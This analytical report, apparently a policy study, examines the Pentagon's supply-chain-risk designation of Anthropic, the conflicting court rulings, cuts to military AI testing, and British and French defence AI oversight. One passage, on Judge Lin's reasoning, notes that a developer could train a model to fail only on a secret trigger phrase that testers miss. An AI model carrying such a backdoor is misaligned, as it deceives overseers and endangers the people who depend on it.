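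Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, and include protection against political favouritism. Peter Girnus, a cyber-security researcher quoted by Kahn, thought the company had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

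Commerce could make its existing power more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on models that have them, using its category for newly controlled items. A developer would then know before launch whether its model needed a licence. The bureau would still have to show that it has the authority to regulate online access, and it would have to publish a threshold while the government keeps its main test of hacking ability secret.

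## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. The Pentagon then used security laws against the company, three months before the Commerce Department used different ones to make it withdraw two models that officials thought unsafe.

### The two exclusions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, under looser terms than those for ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and fires without human approval.

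For about two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not enforce the limits technically, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

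In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records lawfully from data brokers, and a capable model could turn millions of them into profiles of individual people.

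The argument about weapons is mostly about what the product can do, which Anthropic, as its maker, is well placed to judge. But a company has no special authority on what the law should be, which is largely what the surveillance argument is about.

### The deadline

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that accepted this language could no longer forbid a use that the law allows. The order appeared in the department's new AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

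Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude can't easily be both too dangerous for the military to use and so important that the government must compel Anthropic to supply it.

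Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal finding on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

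The negotiations had not quite ended by the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

A typical supply-chain risk is a foreign spy agency hiding a back door in a router before the buyer receives it. Hegseth relied on two laws that guard against such risks but define them differently.

The broader statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person must do this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's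 function, use or operation, or the information on it.

The other law, Section 3252, dates from 2010 and covers only national-security systems. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Last verb in the list | Subvert | Manipulate |
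| Where Anthropic brought its case | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress sent challenges under the 2018 Act straight to the D.C. Circuit and barred other courts from hearing them. It filed both on 9 March.

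On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the Section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced online, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during the United States' war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases. Under these rulings, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported, and other agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

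### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

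Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the four-page memo that served as the main justification for the designation, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

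The government replied that it would have reached the same finding if Anthropic had refused in silence. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that if this was the real fear, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

The security argument also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. A week later, Michael discussed only the danger of a future version arriving with harmful changes. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

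Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why this testing was not enough. This is one of the weaker parts of her reasoning, because a developer could train a model to fail only when its input contains a particular phrase, and testers who did not know the phrase could easily miss the flaw. But any AI supplier could do this, so the danger does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

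Officials' later behaviour did not suggest much fear of sabotage either. By April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using it.

Lin concluded that Section 3252 is aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and does not cover a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he said only that none was available. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

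Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She also rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court's ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The two judges gave the verbs in the definition broad dictionary meanings. "Manipulate" can mean to arrange or control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design to deny a function, even if it has good reasons. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

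The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude as well as writing them into contracts, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also relied on an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question had made officials doubt whether the software would keep working.

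Lin's account makes these facts look less alarming. She described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The majority had a better argument about future versions. Even if Anthropic has no kill switch for an installed model, the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will need newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

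The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety was protected speech, but the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused in June to reverse its decision, the majority decided that any mistake in not giving advance notice had done no harm.

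The two courts' legal conclusions were compatible, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. But the courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority thought he was responding to a failed negotiation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" when the court heard arguments in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her later dissent, she argued that "manipulate" covers only deliberate, deceptive acts because the law lists it after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. By the same reasoning, a rule against "stealing, forging or otherwise handling" tickets would not apply to the clerk who sells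 them. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Her practical objection was that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. The majority's reading could cover any AI company, since all AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could then decide which refusals to treat as threats.

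CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described other threats. But the majority's reading has some support in the text. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where it had earlier written "an adversary" and "subvert", and it is reasonable to think Congress meant to widen the law.

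On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing. Since 2018, the full court had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force.

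### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability and does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Congress and the courts set the legal limits on what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace the president who commands them, while nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

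The armed forces also need tools that work when needed. Suppose a ship's crew uses Claude to sort targets during an attack by dozens of fast boats, with no time for a person to approve every shot. The captain has to know beforehand whether the software will do the task and whether the contract allows it. Michael told the court that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless to the captain.

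Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, developed this argument after Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential tool "reserves control over lawful military uses". Such a supplier can create a risk for soldiers without meaning harm.

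The best reply accepts nearly all of this, including that elected officials should decide military policy and can buy from a company whose terms suit them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The reply objects that Hegseth instead used an anti-sabotage law against Anthropic to get rid of a safeguard. Congress created the power he used after warnings about counterfeit parts and malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

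The Pentagon can answer that ending its own contract would have left Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and the record contained no explanation of why they would not. The Pentagon had also caused part of the problem by depending on Anthropic alone for AI in its classified systems. Michael said in May that the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Several suppliers would give commanders an alternative when one company refuses a task, without anyone having to label that company a threat.

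The Pentagon has also denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic would have blocked little that the Pentagon planned to do by excluding these two uses. Officials could still object on principle to a supplier's veto, but the harm they prevented would have been small compared with the penalty they imposed.

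Congress could resolve much of the dispute by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Permission for "any lawful use" would then be subject to those limits, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Until Congress acts, any such limits depend on what a company can negotiate.

### Pressure to remove a limit

The Pentagon used coercive authority to push Anthropic to be less restrictive, whereas people who want security agencies in charge of AI safety expect such authority to make companies more careful. The Commerce Department's order in June pushed Anthropic towards stronger safeguards. Legal power over developers can therefore make them more or less cautious, depending on what the officials who hold it want.

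In 1992 Congress restricted ozone-depleting chemicals in defence contracts, using contract terms to reduce a risk, whereas in 2026 Hegseth, without a new law, used contract terms to remove limits.

This is a case of subordination, since the two aims conflicted and the Pentagon put military freedom of action first. How much risk increased is harder to say, because it depends on whether Claude is as unreliable with weapons as Anthropic believes, how other suppliers' models compare, and whether the Pentagon's own rules prevent the same mistakes. A contract term the supplier cannot monitor is also a fairly weak safeguard, although it gives a cautious officer or a government lawyer grounds to object.

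The dispute was about limits on use, which are only one part of AI safety. It did not concern Anthropic's work on testing whether Claude could help someone make biological weapons, protecting the model's weights from theft or studying whether the model deceives people. A department that rejects a supplier's limits on surveillance might still be very good at finding security flaws.

Refusing to buy a product is also different from regulating it. The exclusion did not change the version of Claude that a hospital or a student uses, and it gave the Pentagon no power to approve or stop a release. But a large enough customer can still put heavy pressure on a company. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, partly because other customers were afraid of being associated with it. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings would have gone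 furthest, since it covered business unrelated to the military, but the government conceded in court that no statute allowed the ban.

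## Defence AI offices and the weight they give to safety

The dispute with Anthropic was about a supplier's limits, but the Pentagon's own offices judge whether the AI it uses is safe enough. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) spreads AI through the armed forces and develops ways to test it. The Pentagon has paid for some valuable safety research, but since 2025 its leaders have cut independent testing and told staff that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

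### The Pentagon's AI office

CDAO began work in 2022. Its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, which was meant to make the office "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the deputy secretary transferred the office to the under secretary for research and engineering (CDAO 2025), Emil Michael, who later negotiated with Anthropic. Some analysts warned that the move could bury AI work inside a larger organisation, while Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said it let the office work faster (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)). The office has had four permanent chiefs since the start of 2023, which makes it hard for anyone to see a long testing programme through.

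Outsiders can't easily tell how much CDAO spends on safety. Martin (2025), in *Breaking Down the DOD’s Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, puts its fiscal 2025 budget at $139.9 million. But *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a page from the government-spending tracking company HigherGov, lists a request of $371.8 million for just one of the office's budget lines that year. The two figures probably cover different parts of its work.

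Some of the money goes to safety. ExecutiveGov's list of projects includes testing tools, responsible-AI tools and best practices for assurance (gathering evidence that a system is good enough for its intended use). The list also includes smart sensors, so only part of the total is for safety. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* reports that the Pentagon is consolidating and realigning its responsible-AI funding, which will make the money harder to track.

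If even a tenth of the $371.8 million went to testing, that would be about $37 million, more than three times what Congress gives CAISI each year. The Pentagon may well outspend the civilian centre on testing AI, but nobody can confirm this from the published budgets.

The office's largest deals with AI companies were for using AI. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. Some of that money may pay for testing the prototypes, but the contract ceilings don't show how much.

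In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the current chief of CDAO, described the office's achievements to a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He said the office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, where it had once taken years. The GenAI.mil platform had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. The office had trained about 30,000 people to use the platform, or one for every 40 users. In the war with Iran, he said, the office's software had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut some targeting work from days to seconds.

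Stanley's measures of success were all about speed and use, and he did not report how often the software was wrong. If it had misidentified 1% of those targets and nobody had noticed, American forces would have struck about 130 wrong targets. The real rate could be much lower. His silence is only weak evidence that nobody measured it, because the hearing was about technology in general and error rates may be secret.

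### Cuts to the independent test office

The people who build or buy a weapon have an incentive to believe that it works. Congress therefore requires the Pentagon to have a separate office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee realistic tests of major weapons, including those that use AI. A drone's software may recognise tanks perfectly on a sunny test range but fail in smoke or when the enemy covers the tanks with branches. The office is supposed to find such failures before soldiers depend on the drone.

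On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office to give up any work the law did not require. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that redundant work was slowing the delivery of good weapons. The office would keep 46 of its 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the office also lost its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

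Hegseth expected staff cuts at the Pentagon's independent test office to save $300 million a year, 30 times CAISI's annual appropriation (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025)). Defence status had brought testers far more money than a civilian body could expect, but it did not protect that money from a secretary who thought testing took too long.

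In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said that cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office could get weapons to the forces sooner but might remove critical independent oversight. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell by 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

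The partial recovery suggests that even the Pentagon thought the first cut went too far. GAO found several reasons for the shorter list of programmes, so staff cuts do not explain all of it. But GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of classified programmes and of those the Pentagon buys through a faster process. New AI systems could easily fall into either group.

The office had stronger legal protection than CAISI. Congress had created it by law, so Hegseth could shrink it but not close it.

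### Speed as policy

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January required the whole organisation to move quickly. It is best known for requiring "any lawful use" terms in contracts, but its instructions on testing may matter more for safety. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, so it is unclear whether he meant models that pursue their own aims or ones that make mistakes.

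The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate where they slow down experiments and the delivery of new systems. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech that month. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Michael, as under secretary, sets up this board, and CDAO reports to him, so the official responsible for spreading AI quickly also controls the body that can waive its safety tests.

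The strategy also requires CDAO to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. Testers would have to work out within that time how a new model behaves in each important military task, unless they had seen it earlier. The strategy makes fast updating a main criterion for choosing suppliers, so a company that wanted longer for testing could lose business.

CDAO must report each month on how quickly projects deploy AI. It must also measure how much people use each system and how the system affects their missions, and project funding will depend largely on these measures. The strategy has no matching requirement to report accidents or errors. A project manager who delays a system for a month to fix a rare but deadly fault will score worse on the required measure of speed and may get no credit for preventing an accident.

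There is a reasonable case for working this way. The strategy calls for continuous field experiments with feedback within days, which can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss. An old model may also be less reliable than its replacement. But users notice common faults more readily than rare ones. A thousand clerks will soon find that a chatbot gets dates wrong, whereas soldiers may use a targeting system for months before meeting the one situation in which it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

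Congress has pushed the other way to some extent. The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2026 defence bill both directed the Pentagon to develop rules for governing AI and set up a team to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The board cannot waive requirements that Congress writes into law.

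### Weapons reviews and safety research

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves twice, before development and again before the forces receive them. Developers must show through realistic tests that the weapon works as expected against an enemy trying to interfere with it, and that failures are unlikely to cause unintended attacks.

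Senior review of weapons is a real safeguard, and few civilian products face anything as strict. But the reviews rarely become public, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons they have changed. The deputy secretary can also waive a review when the military need is urgent. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve generally doesn't need one, even if the person has only seconds to decide.

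The future of Directive 3000.09 is uncertain. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive and pressed defence agencies to adopt new models quickly, according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

CDAO has made tools for projects that the directive does not cover. In 2023 it published a Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides teams through a system's risks from first design to monitoring in use. Its plans for fiscal 2025 and 2026 included trials of the toolkit and new software for testing safety and performance. CDAO has also produced findings that people could act on. In an exercise it reported in January 2025, more than 200 health workers and analysts tested language models for summarising medical notes and giving medical advice, and found over 800 possible faults and biases.

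The Pentagon also pays for safety research through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). From 2019, its GARD programme studied ways to protect AI from deception, such as a printed pattern that stops image-recognition software from detecting a vehicle. GARD researchers released free tools for testing models against such tricks, and DARPA passed the work to CDAO in 2024. The tools can also help companies test self-driving cars.

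DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had the clearest results. For two years, teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the August 2025 final, their systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Prizes totalled $29.5 million, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

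DARPA's competition is good evidence for spending defence money on AI safety, because the results protect hospitals and power companies as well as the armed forces. It is weaker evidence that a defence agency had to run the project. DARPA's partner was a civilian health-research agency, and the work depended on prize money and published software, neither of which requires secrecy. But DARPA has long experience of running such contests, and a civilian agency might not have done it as well.

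### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence also wants to adopt AI quickly, but its rules give officials clearer instructions about when to stop. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to nearly every defence project that uses AI, from recruitment software to drones, but excludes ordinary office tools when the risk is low.

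Under JSP 936, a project team rates the ethical risk that will remain once its safeguards are in place, considering both how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The rating determines who can approve the project:

| Remaining risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The part of the ministry that runs the project |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
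| Severe or critical | The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers |

If a system is causing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks, staff must safely halt it until they can manage the risk. For example, a team would have to withdraw target-recognition software that began to confuse ambulances with army trucks. Projects that use AI in attacks get special attention whatever their rating.

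But JSP 936 also accepts that a project may sometimes have to trade ethical risks against military needs, as long as a senior officer makes sure somebody identifies and manages the result. Its cover note calls the rules an "aiming point", because many of the tools teams needed to follow them were still in development.

A year later, in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence judged that it was still at a "formative stage". It reported that 17 defence organisations, including the army and the nuclear-weapons establishment, had each named a senior officer for responsible AI, and that more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The officers make sure that good procedures exist and report on them every year, but they do not test or certify systems themselves.

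The ministry's Defence AI Centre supports this work. It develops common assurance methods and has published a handbook that shows suppliers what evidence the ministry expects, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The centre's budget does not show what Britain spends on defence AI safety, because much of the work happens inside individual projects. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) warn that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets need to cover training, skills and technical checks.

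On paper, the British approach is more cautious than the Pentagon's strategy. A British official who finds a serious fault can cite a rule when stopping a project, while a Pentagon official has to argue against an instruction to remove delays. The difference may be smaller in practice, because American weapons are still subject to Directive 3000.09 and British organisations are still learning to use JSP 936.

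### Reliable for whom

JSP 936 defines dependability by how far the user can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly. With most products, other people want much the same thing, as a reliable brake protects pedestrians as well as the driver. But a weapon is meant to harm somebody, and the rules distinguish harmful side effects from "intended military effects".

A missile that always hits the chosen building is reliable for the crew that fires it, but that does not protect a family inside if the crew chose the wrong building. Reliability may also increase the total danger if it makes leaders more willing to attack, or if a rival rushes to build the same weapon with less testing. Halons similarly protected tank crews while damaging the ozone layer for everyone.

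Making a weapon reliable can still protect people other than its users, since a missile that hits its target kills fewer bystanders than one that strays. JSP 936 also requires teams to identify the civilians a system could affect and assess the effects on them. But a government cannot use it to judge whether the world would be safer if every country had the weapon, and no defence ministry has the job of answering that question.

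A defence office that spends heavily on testing may help its soldiers a great deal but do little for AI safety as a whole. DARPA's competition reduced risk for everyone because it fixed software that civilians also use. A more accurate targeting system might reduce risk to bystanders, but a test that only makes a military chatbot answer faster reduces neither kind of risk.

### Whether urgency lowers standards

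*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, argues that the supposed AI race with China is eroding standards that survived the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop methods for deciding how safe a dangerous technology must be. Starr thought experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

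Engineers can turn such a decision into a target for a particular system. One common scale has four levels, based on how often a protective system fails when needed. At the lowest level it fails in 1% to 10% of cases, and at the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. The system's makers then have to produce evidence that it meets the target where people will use it.

Khlaaf and West think that AI developers and AI safety groups have replaced this process with looser ones. When a company tests a general model for dangerous abilities, it learns little about whether the model can identify targets in bad weather. They also object that companies use established terms such as "safety case" for work that engineers in aviation or nuclear power would not accept. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. A military buyer who sees the term might believe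 that a model had met a much stricter standard than it had. They fear that lower military standards will eventually spread to civilian systems.

Hegseth's later strategy closely fits Khlaaf and West's prediction. It accepts more risk because of a race, and it sets targets for speed but none for failure rates. But Khlaaf and West blame the technology industry more than the armed forces, and they want the military to keep its traditional standards. Their argument supports putting strict engineers, some of whom work for defence agencies, in charge of military AI.

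The strongest argument against holding military AI to a stricter standard is that delay can kill people too. Suppose a ship's crew misses 5% of incoming missiles and a new AI system misses 2%. Keeping the AI off the ship until it meets a stricter standard would leave the crew in more danger. JSP 936 allows this reasoning by letting teams ask whether a new system performs at least as well as what it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison with human crews still matters, but average miss rates are not enough on their own, since a single faulty update could blind every ship in a fleet at once.

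Their criticism of general tests also goes too far. No standard for a particular weapon would show that a public chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, so governments need both broad tests of what models can do and narrow tests of how they perform in use.

Even so, the argument about delay depends on knowing that the AI misses 2% of missiles rather than 10%. Only testing can establish that, so urgency is a good reason to test faster with more staff and a poor reason to cut testers.

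### What security professionals think

Many people who work in national security seem more worried than the Pentagon's strategy suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there. They came from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the State Department, Congress and elsewhere.

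The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of survey respondents put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more. The survey defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least 10 million people. It also asked how high a risk of catastrophe respondents would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the actual risk was at or above their own limit. That figure includes people whose estimate equalled their limit, so the share who found the risk too high may be smaller.

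Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the median respondent saw a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. In its press release, the institute wrongly says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

Respondents agreed more about limits on AI. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56% supported a ban on AI killing people without human authorisation. Among the 42 who answered the cyber-security questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI. They most often named slow responses (59%) as a major weakness in defending against AI threats.

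The 111 people surveyed may not represent everyone who runs defence AI. The Institute for Security and Technology deliberately looked for people with significant experience in fields such as intelligence, cyber-security and military planning. According to its report, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said it had found this group very hard to reach in the past. People who were already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer more than 70 questions about it.

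The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The think tank says its funders do not determine its conclusions, but a funder with strong views can still affect which questions a survey includes.

Despite these weaknesses, the survey suggests that many security professionals care about catastrophic risk, although they work or have worked for organisations that reward speed. Respondents also complained that the government cannot evaluate AI independently and relies on the industry's expertise. Cybersecurity Dive linked this complaint to a fear that companies will end up controlling their own regulation.

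Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's main AI office, makes the same point in the survey's foreword. He learned from the Pentagon's early AI projects that algorithms fail where data is poor, testing is inadequate and the stakes are highest. He and his co-author, Philip Reiner, want more testing capacity inside and outside government.

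## France's defence-led institute and the EU's civilian regulator

France has put its AI safety institute under a defence and security body, but the institute has no legal power over developers. The EU's AI Office, a civilian regulator, can demand a company's documents, test its models and order it to withdraw them. The EU's AI Act applies in France too, so both bodies deal with the same companies under the same law.

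### INESIA

The French government launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. According to the website Indiplomacy, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), part of the prime minister's office, leads it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The SGDSN coordinates security policy across ministries and prepares the president's defence council meetings. INESIA is therefore an example of putting a national-security agency in charge of AI safety, although the agency shares that role with an economic directorate.

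LNE (2025) lists itself and three other bodies as members:

- ANSSI, the national cyber-security agency, which is part of the SGDSN
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory

ANSSI is the only security agency in INESIA. Much of the group's experience in testing AI comes from LNE, which had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by the time INESIA opened.

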